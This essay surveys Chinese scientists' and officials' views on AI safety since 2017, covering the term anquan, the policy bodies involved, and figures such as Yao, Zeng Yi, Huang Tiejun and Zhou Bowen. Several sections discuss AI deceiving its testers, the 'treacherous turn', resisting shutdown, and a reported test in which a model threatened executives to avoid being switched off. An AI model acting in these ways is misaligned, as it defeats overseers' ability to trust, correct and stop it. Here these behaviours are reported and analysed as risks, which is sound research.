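# Chinese scientists' and policymakers' views on AI safety since 2017, and how competition with the United States shapes them

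## Who speaks on AI safety in China, and what the Chinese word for safety covers

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, whether people misuse it, it malfunctions, or it acts against its developers' intentions. It entered Chinese national policy in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and committed to writing laws, ethical norms and safety rules along the way. Since then, Chinese scientists, officials, Communist Party bodies and companies have taken positions on dangers ranging from politically forbidden chatbot answers and job losses to people losing control of AI altogether. These positions differ considerably. They are also hard to interpret because China is a one-party state that limits public speech and competes with the United States for leadership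 in AI.

Much of the disagreement is about which dangers deserve attention. Near-term risks are harms that current AI systems cause or could soon cause, such as false information, fraud, data leaks and unemployment. Catastrophic risks are harms as severe as mass death or humanity permanently losing control of its future. Researchers who fear catastrophe often worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it.

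Chinese authors sometimes treat all of this in one document. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that also tests AI models, issued such a report in 2025, and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated part of it in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report lists lapses of "value alignment" (a model departing from the values its makers intended) among the unknown risks. It also lists junk content as a danger to society; such content had led one news platform to block more than 930,000 AI-generated items. Listing a risk does not necessarily mean giving it priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence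 (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) might escape human control. The think tank still ranked the danger medium to low because it thought the event unlikely in the near term.

### One word, two meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It is the word used in "AI safety", and, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out, it is also part of the compounds for national security and cybersecurity. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

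Translating the word as "safe" rather than "secure" can change a statement's meaning considerably. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the state, called in a 2018 speech for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". Sheehan concluded from the context that leaders who used the phrase in those years meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. With "safe", the phrase sounds more like a call for machines that obey their operators.

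In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called in its official English text for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a regulator. The State Council's 2017 plan had a very similar clause, which DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) translates as "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system". Both clauses use the Chinese word *anquan*, so the different English words don't show that official concern moved from security to safety. Evidence of a shift has to come from the surrounding text, and Sheehan found some in the 2024 document, where the clause appears near provisions on food, drugs, biosafety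 and disaster relief.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, objects to generous readings of the word. In December 2024 leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an *anquan* pledge whose English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement about catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with a technical standard released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and of AI services. The standard requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". Ten of the pledge's signatories had contributed to the standard. When Colville asked approved chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange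 programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work for ethnic cultures.

That is good evidence that censorship forms part of *anquan* in Chinese licensing, and Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) reports that political requirements are increasingly present in such standards. It is weaker evidence that the signatories meant only censorship by the word, since by Colville's own account some of the 31 risks match international ones. The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, also puts development before safety, reversing the English order (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

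### Party, ministries, scholars and companies

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) models AI policy as passing through four layers. The process starts with a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. The outlook of Xi and the Party then defines the problem. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and the bureaucracies write the rules. Ideas also move back and forth between these layers. Xi can dictate policy where he takes a close interest, as he did with the pandemic lockdowns, but as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had done so with AI. State media did not credit him with directing the rules, and many provisions traced back to think tanks and academics.

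The agency leading China's AI policy has changed since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the Ministry of Science and Technology as the leader from 2017 to early 2020, a period of heavy investment and few rules. The CAC, which originally focused on online content, dominated from 2020. From late 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, gained influence. It was the second agency to sign the 2023 rules for generative AI, and the order of signatures affects budgets and careers in the Chinese bureaucracy. The CAC also works through a standards committee, TC260 (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework as a comprehensive statement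 of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

Some of the people who lead AI research in China also help write the rules. Zhou Bowen directs the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, which first met in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists his vice-chairs, who come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, two state bodies for information security, and CAICT. Several of the best-known academics who speak on AI safety are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

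Such scholars often carry more weight in policy advice than company heads do. Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. In China, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, while business leaders are less eager and less able to steer public debate. One reason for their reticence is that Xi blocked the stock-market debut of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government. Senior scientists also have direct access to top leaders. Gao Wen of Peking University once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's body of senior leaders, and Zheng Nanning briefed it in April 2025. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng warned at that summer's conference in Shanghai about losing control of AI that improves itself.

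Companies still influence policy at times, mostly in private. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the final text in July was softer. Singer and Sheehan also note that Party leaders have invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings since the start-up DeepSeek caught up with the leading American models in early 2025, so the gap in access may be closing. Geopolitechs finds that much of the intense scholarly debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policy.

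### The plan of 2017 and an early outside reading

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to exceed 10 trillion. The plan treated AI as a new focus of international competition and sought a "first-mover advantage", but acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

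The plan set a separate timetable for safety: ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the first laws and a capacity for "security assessment and control" by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. It listed mostly social and legal dangers, such as disrupted employment, violated privacy and strained international norms. Officials were to watch the effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan also called for accountability for designers, an early-warning mechanism, test platforms and international study of problems such as "robot alienation", which it did not explain.

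In the plan, "controllable" mostly describes the *development* of AI, so it refers more to the state steering a technology than to an operator stopping a machine. Its drafters also expected AI to help the state read "group cognition and psychological changes" and so keep society stable.

Many foreign readers took the plan as the start of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to that year. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) disputed several common beliefs, including that China acts as a single top-down body and that hardly anyone there discusses AI ethics and safety. He noted that the plan was the Chinese government's first outline of AI safety measures but gave no further specifics.

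Ding found little contact between Chinese researchers and Western safety work. Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, one worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 researchers for safety research, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's letter against autonomous weapons, three were based in China, all in Hong Kong. As a counterexample, Ding cited a 2017 book by researchers from the technology company Tencent and from CAICT, who called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua's law school advised people to embrace AI and not worry too much, while the head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to address the problems in advance.

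The head counts measure attendance at Western events, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers thought. The book is better evidence, but it mixes motives by also presenting leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to seize the strategic high ground.

### Chronology

The dates of most of the main events up to 2025 are in Sheehan or in Singer and Sheehan, and the dates of the 2026 events are in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

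- July 2017: the State Council issued its AI development plan.
- September 2021: the science ministry's expert committee published ethical norms that include human control of AI.
- October and November 2022: the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- July 2023: the CAC and six other bodies issued rules for generative AI.
- October and November 2023: Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in Britain.
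- July 2024: the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety/security.
- January and February 2025: DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris.
- September 2025: TC260 published version 2.0 of its safety framework.
- May 2026: China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI.
- July to September 2026: Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, TC260 published version 3.0, and Xi met President Trump.

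### Belief behind constrained speech

Public statements are poor evidence of belief when people can be penalized for saying the wrong thing. Sheehan writes that few participants in China's debate on AI rules go against Party ideology, and that no proposal contradicting Xi's stated wishes is considered. Within those limits he found the debate unusually lively, because the questions are technical and no ministry has decades of interests to defend. A law professor who attacks a clause in a draft regulation therefore probably means it, but it is harder to know whether she means it when she endorses a phrase that Xi has already used. An adviser may play up a danger because leaders have begun to mention it, or play it down because leaders are more afraid of falling behind the United States.

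Sheehan does not treat China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration as proof of concern about frontier AI, because signing placed no new requirements on China and its officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan qualifies the claim that fear of unemployment reaches high officials with "as best as we can tell". The public's views are also hard to judge. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that, for a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism about AI and fear of it can look the same from outside.

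People are free of some of that pressure in private interviews. From his conversations with Chinese policy actors and his reading of the rules, Sheehan concluded that the people who wrote the rules cared little about making China a world model for AI governance, despite the official rhetoric. But foreigners can interview only those who are willing and free to meet them, and that group may be shrinking. Singer and Sheehan describe directives that leading AI researchers avoid travel to the United States, and reports that some DeepSeek employees have surrendered their passports.

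Translations let foreigners read what Chinese authors wrote for one another. The CAICT report cites Stanford University's AI Index and a German study of attacks on chatbots, so its authors clearly follow foreign work. Ding told EdTechReview that Chinese thinkers know a great deal about Western debates, but that Western thinkers do not know much about Chinese ones. However, foreigners mostly see what a handful of translators choose, and the *China x AI Reference List* (2025) cautions readers who don't know Chinese against forming strong views from a few English sources.

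Conduct is harder to fake because it takes money and time. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the key test is whether Chinese developers keep the safety commitments they have signed. Ding tracked CAICT's safety benchmark. In April 2024 its topics included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods. CAICT may have lost interest in the other tests, or it may have kept running them without publishing the results.

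## Scientists who warn that advanced AI could escape human control

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explained why an AI system might stop obeying people, almost three years before CAICT tested models for an "appeal for power". Seven Chinese researchers wrote the paper as part of a strategy study that the Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for. The last two listed are Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and Gao Wen, who led the Politburo's study session on AI. Gao has since told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters most, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report.

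"Security" in the paper's English title again translates *anquan*, and here the text makes it fairly clear that the word means safety. The paper discusses hackers and faked videos, but its main subject is a machine that no longer does what people tell it. Others in China had worried about this earlier. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It was still a minority interest in 2021, and the paper complained that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe.

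### The argument of the 2021 paper

The argument assumes that people can build AGI, and Liu and colleagues cite several Chinese scientists who disputed this. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, wrote in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and true AI was still far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected it to take decades. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher, reported in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream academics did not pursue AGI, and he advised against trying. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity would never be satisfied with weak AI. The 2021 paper is closer to Huang's view. Liu and colleagues thought that detailed study of human and animal brains might, within 20 years, supply the design for a computer that could run AGI.

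The next premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. People could control the first version of an AGI. That version could then write the rules for its own development, possibly far more efficiently than people could, and each improvement would speed up the next. The paper uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which human skills form a landscape, height represents a skill's difficulty for computers, and a rising sea covers the skills that computers have mastered. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because machines then replace people in AI research.

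According to the paper, AI is no cause for worry while it is weak, but once it surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep following orders. The paper calls this danger the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win. The paper compares supervising such a system to supervising an employee who can analyse their circumstances and adopt different conduct for each. Good behaviour in early laboratory tests would therefore tell developers little about how the system would behave later.

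The last premise, which appears only in the paper's conclusion, is that "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" if AI at some stage sets off an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of such improvements.

### What the authors proposed to do

For the research stage, they first recommended that engineers develop a mathematical account of why deep learning works and find out what each part of a model contributes. They also recommended restricting what an AGI can do. They imagined a system with one network that holds its values and another that chooses its actions. Rules are hard to impose on the values network because it is so complex, so engineers would put explicit rules on the actions instead and block wrong ones individually. Separate monitoring would interrupt the system if its behaviour began to drift. They also wanted common standards for model designs, training methods,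 datasets and safety guarantees.

For the stage when AGI is in use, the paper follows Bostrom closely in discussing how to shape the system's motives. Developers could write rules directly, but a rule against harming humans requires definitions of "harm" and "human". They could specify a goal, but a machine with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. They could give the system a goal that limits its ambitions. They could start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent, although its motives might change in the process. Or they could describe a procedure by which the AI works out the right norms for itself. The paper also proposes international cooperation and training more Chinese specialists.

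None of these proposals amounts to a solution, and some are muddled. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay on Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang, describes them as "a ramble of some related thoughts". For example, they describe evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but then describe reproducing the evolution of those values as extremely difficult and requiring the simulation of a whole brain. The proposals also contain a contradiction that the essay doesn't mention. They recommend building AGI on meta-learning, so that it can acquire new knowledge by itself, but conclude that AGI should serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative".

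### The weakest premise

The word "inevitably" is the hardest part of the argument to defend. The paper states early on that it is unknown whether an AGI's decisions will affect human survival, and nothing later in the paper justifies the stronger claim.

Bostrom's book supplies some of the missing steps. He argues that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field) whose goal left people out would therefore have a reason to take what people need and to stop them from switching it off. This is a reason for alarm, but it doesn't make catastrophe certain. Self-improvement might be slow enough for people to correct mistakes, or training might produce goals that include human welfare. Liu and colleagues don't rule out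 either possibility, and they even recommend a "controlled intelligence explosion", which would be pointless if catastrophe were unavoidable. Perhaps by "default" they meant what happens if nobody takes precautions, in which case the important question is how difficult the precautions are.

The argument doesn't need consciousness either, because a system doesn't have to feel anything to pursue a goal and work out that people might obstruct it. The Substack essay interprets "consciousness" in the argument as something like a system's awareness of its own situation and its capacity to scheme, and the argument is better with that reading.

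The remaining argument is stronger and has more modest premises. Engineers can't determine a trained system's objectives by inspecting its internals. Its behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will act once it is more capable. Self-improvement could also leave people unable to correct it. If all of that is true, developers could build a dangerous system without knowing it and might get only one attempt, so even a moderate chance of bad goals justifies great caution. The good behaviour of today's chatbots doesn't refute this argument, since a deceptive system would also behave well at first. It doesn't support the argument either, so proponents need other evidence, such as models caught deceiving their testers.

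### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Andrew Yao's warning draws on his own field, the theory of computation. At Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, he said that AGI was coming faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, had no theoretical guarantees, according to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Computer scientists can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, or that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large trained model will behave. Yao also said that AI experts had come to believe in recent years that AGI may be more intelligent than people and therefore difficult to control. He called safety governance a long-term project, according to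 GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), which uses his Chinese name.

Yao's most alarming remarks are available only second-hand. He called AI a greater existential threat to humans than nuclear or biological weapons, according to *Nükleerden bile tehlikeli! Henry Kissinger’ın Çinlilerle yaptığı ziyaretin perde arkasındaki konu*, the Turkish newspaper Takvim's summary of an analysis in The Economist after the Third Plenum of 2024.

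In June 2025 a speaker warned that large models would start deceiving people when they were intelligent enough, and said that existential risks deserved attention. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) attributes the warning to Yao, but relies on a South China Morning Post story whose headline mentions only a "Chinese AI expert". The attribution is plausible because the remark fits what Yao said in Shanghai a month later. However, MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled the memo to persuade readers that China is ready to cooperate. Such deception would worsen the problem Yao raised, because developers without proofs depend on tests, and a model that deceives its testers makes the tests unreliable.

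In October 2023 Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), together with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. Senior Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements at its meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings up to 2026.

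Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Yenching Academy's account of a lecture he gave in November 2025.

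In an interview in March 2024, Zeng predicted that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". Such a system could harm people without hating them, as people harm ants when they pave a field. Zeng added that many people expect superintelligence to compete with humans for resources, which is close to Bostrom's argument. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

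Yao wants research to produce a proof that a system will stay within certain limits, whatever it is trying to do, while Zeng wants the system itself to have a reason to care about people. A proof would be more reassuring, but it would first require a mathematical definition of "safe", and Liu and colleagues had already struggled to define "harm". Zeng's approach avoids that definition, but people would have to verify the system's motive, which is hard if it can deceive them.

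If AGI is coming faster than expected and giving it a reason to protect people takes decades, AGI is likely to arrive before that work is done. Neither man draws this conclusion in the statements above, but it follows from the two together, and it is a good argument for delaying AGI.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang has thought about these questions for longer than most of his colleagues, and was hopeful for much of that time. In a January 2015 newspaper article, he argued that there was no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" by copying the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and would let people overcome their physical limits, but conceded that he might be too optimistic and that it was unclear whether "angels or devils" would arrive. Six years later, he co-wrote the paper describing the default outcome as catastrophic.

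Huang's forecast has changed less than his tone. In 2015 he expected AGI around 2045, a slower timetable than Yao's. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would do everything people can do and run orders of magnitude faster, and he asked what would be left for humans. He also distinguishes dangers that are obvious at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from those that build up unnoticed, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He puts the spread of low-quality AI text in the second group.

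It is hard to tell what Huang thinks should be done. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he argued against slowing AI down, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. This is a reasonable reply to the danger of criminals using AI, because defenders can use it too. It works less well against loss of control, because if the defense is itself an advanced AI system, people need to know that it is trustworthy, and they lack the guarantee Yao described for that system too.

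Huang has also said that society should invest as much in responding to AI's risks as in developing it, but he doubted that it would. He may have been right to doubt it, since the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the same essay. The academy is a state-backed laboratory that built some of China's first large language models.

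Zhang Bo thought in 2018 that true AI was far off, but he thinks people have already lost control of AI. In a 2022 speech he said that researchers had expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence, but that it had happened while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can reliably steer or explain a neural network. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with modern learning from data. But he also thinks control has a limit, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. However, he was making the point before ChatGPT made it a popular subject.

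### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou Bowen says that he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but his public work on safety is more recent. In July 2024, soon after he became director of Shanghai AI Lab, he warned about the risks of generative AI, such as data leaks (Sun, 2024). His best-known proposal is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, progress would follow a 45-degree line. A flatter line means that capability is growing faster than safety.

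The image is easy to remember but hard to apply, because capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a gain in one equals a gain in the other. If safety starts far behind, equal progress leaves it just as far behind. Zhou's rule also leaves open whether a laboratory should slow down when safety falls behind or simply hire more safety researchers. Shortly before Zhou introduced his graph, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, had published a similar one with dangerous capabilities and protective measures as its axes. METR's version seems more useful, because a tester can ask whether a particular protection is good enough for a particular danger, such as help with a cyberattack.

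Zhou and his co-authors also offered a plan for staying on the line, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". They adapted it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished between noticing that two things go together, acting to change one of them, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. On the lowest rung, developers train a model on examples until its behaviour is roughly acceptable. On the middle rung, they gain finer control through interventions such as feedback on its answers and research into its inner workings. On the top rung, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Zhou and his co-authors thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already partly reached the top rung.

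*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises how the entries are sorted into rungs. "Unlearning", which often means retraining a model to drop unwanted behaviour, is on the bottom rung, while training on human feedback, a fairly similar process, is on the middle one. Several entries are research goals that no one has yet achieved. A deeper problem is that the top rung relies on the system's own reflection. If a capable model can deceive people, they should distrust its account of its values. A developer would need the middle rung, the ability to look inside the model and intervene, to be secure before trusting the top one.

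Zhou has put more resources behind his view than Huang has. Zhou's Shanghai AI Lab is among the most active Chinese institutions in safety research and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also has its own framework for managing frontier risks. Zhou now wants to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. The lab's main example, SafeWork-R1, is less radical than the slogan, because its developers trained it much as others train leading models, first on examples of reasoning and then by rewarding answers that a program could check.

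### Xue Lan and the open letters

Xue Lan is a scholar of government. On the April 2026 panel with Sanders and Zeng, he complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI says that Xue, like Yao and Zeng, has expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes only his comments on those agreements, and someone concerned about trade or privacy could have said the same. Better evidence of Xue's concern about extreme risks is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. He wrote it with Yao, Zhang Yaqin, the Shanghai political scientist Gao Qiqi, and a group of mostly Western researchers led by Bengio.

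Co-authors share responsibility for a paper's whole argument, and this paper warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. It called for large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. That is less than Huang's equal investment, but it can be checked in financial accounts, unlike Zhou's equal pace. The paper also called for governments to prepare to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if dangerous abilities appeared.

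Zeng and Huang both signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No Chinese laboratory had yet matched GPT-4, so the pause would mainly have stopped American companies, and a Chinese scientist could support it with little harm to Chinese AI. The signatures are decent evidence that the two men took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown in China.

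Zeng and Zhang Yaqin also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement endorses no particular policy, so both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully can sign it.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much stricter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Zeng's remarks on the 2026 panel are closely in line with this position, since by his account the scientific condition is far from being met. Huang's preference for strengthening safeguards rather than reducing capability is not, and Zhou's rule would let capability keep growing as long as safety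 grew with it.

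## The view that development comes first and extreme risks are remote

At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Gao Wen, by contrast, described AGI as a distant possibility, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Gao also gave a talk on the safety risks of AGI at the same conference. According to a summary by Concordia AI (2024), he discussed technical flaws in the systems, dangers that come with further progress, and ethical problems from both proper use and misuse. Although he considered AGI distant, he proposed remedies similar to those in the 2021 paper he co-wrote on machines escaping control.

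People who put development first have several reasons. Some think AGI is far off, or that today's language models cannot lead to it. Some think that falling behind other countries is more dangerous than anything AI is likely to do. Others care mainly about what AI can do in factories, hospitals and shops, so they worry about whether it works properly there. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others.

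### Doubts about AGI and language models

Large language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and developers have improved them mostly by adding data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, collects statements from ten senior Chinese scientists who doubt that this is enough to reach AGI.

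Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, holds the strongest version of this view. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. In his view, nobody can interpret these models, they may leak data, and they lack causal and mathematical reasoning, so making them bigger will not produce general intelligence. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says the models use too much data and computing power, lose what they learned earlier, and cannot detect or explain their own errors.

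Others make the weaker claim that language models are incomplete but not a dead end. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thinks that scaling the models up still has a long way to go. He doubts that scaling alone will reach AGI and wants models to be "embodied in the world", for example in robots. Zhang Yaqin says language models do not truly understand the physical world, and would combine them with knowledge of physical principles.

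Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 on the weaknesses of language models. Several of the scientists they quote helped write these papers, which is good evidence that the doubts are sincere. The papers don't show how common the doubts are, because Hannas and colleagues picked ones that fitted the theme. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, calls scepticism about large models "the prevailing consensus", but relies on a survey published in March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot came out. Fu concedes that some experts may have changed their minds.

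Scientists who doubt the current approach to AI can still consider AI dangerous. Three of the ten scientists in the CSET study, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin, each signed at least one of the 2023 statements on AI risk. Zeng thinks AI must imitate the structure of the brain to be truly meaningful and beneficial to people, but he also warns that AI could cause human extinction.

Zhang Bo is just as hard to place, because he gives priority to near-term problems but doesn't deny the larger risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him calling the flaws of current AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", referring to biased algorithms and fraud with faked videos. In 2022 he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. Yet he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and said that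 people will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are.

Zhu thinks people distrust large models partly because the models don't share human values, and he wants to build an autonomous system that is driven by values instead of data and sets its own tasks. A researcher worried about loss of control would probably find this more alarming than a chatbot, unless someone could reliably check the system's values. Even if Zhu is right that language models can't reach AGI, his alternative doesn't remove the problem that Yao and Zeng describe.

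### The doubts in late 2026

Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) repeated the claim that the "brute-force era" of AI was hitting a wall. Models' performance since the CSET study gives that claim little support. By autumn 2026 the best systems built on language models could solve research-level mathematics problems and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Zhu's statement that they lack mathematical reasoning no longer accurately describes what they can do. Zhu might still be right that they do not reason as people do, but we can infer little from that about how powerful or dangerous they could become.

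Tang's weaker claim, that scale alone would be insufficient, has held up better and may well be right. Besides making models larger, developers rewarded them for answers that a program could check, let them work through problems at length before answering, and gave them tools. But the language model remained at the centre of these systems, and developers didn't have to copy the brain or start again with the kind of design Zhu prefers.

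The criticism about the physical world has also held up fairly well. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that China had a real lead in hardware, but software, training and the handling of objects held the robots back.

Whether AGI is still distant depends partly on its definition. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work". This definition is less demanding than Zhu's, and AI has come much closer to meeting it for work done at a computer. After ChatGPT appeared, a text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research put true AGI perhaps ten or even twenty years away. That forecast could still prove right under a demanding definition, but it is a weak reason to postpone safety research if, as Zeng believes,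 such research could take decades.

A system may also become dangerous before it can do everything a person can. Fu reports that Yao cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. He was probably describing a staged test, so the case is weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. But it shows that a language model can act against its operators without the brain-like design that Zhu and Zeng consider necessary for real intelligence.

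### Backwardness as the larger danger

Chinese scholars and policy advisers discussing AI policy often quote the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan calls the phrase long-standing, and the idea is certainly older than the current debate. In May 2014, Xi told an Asian security summit in Shanghai that development was the greatest security for most countries in Asia, though he was talking about the region's economies, not AI.

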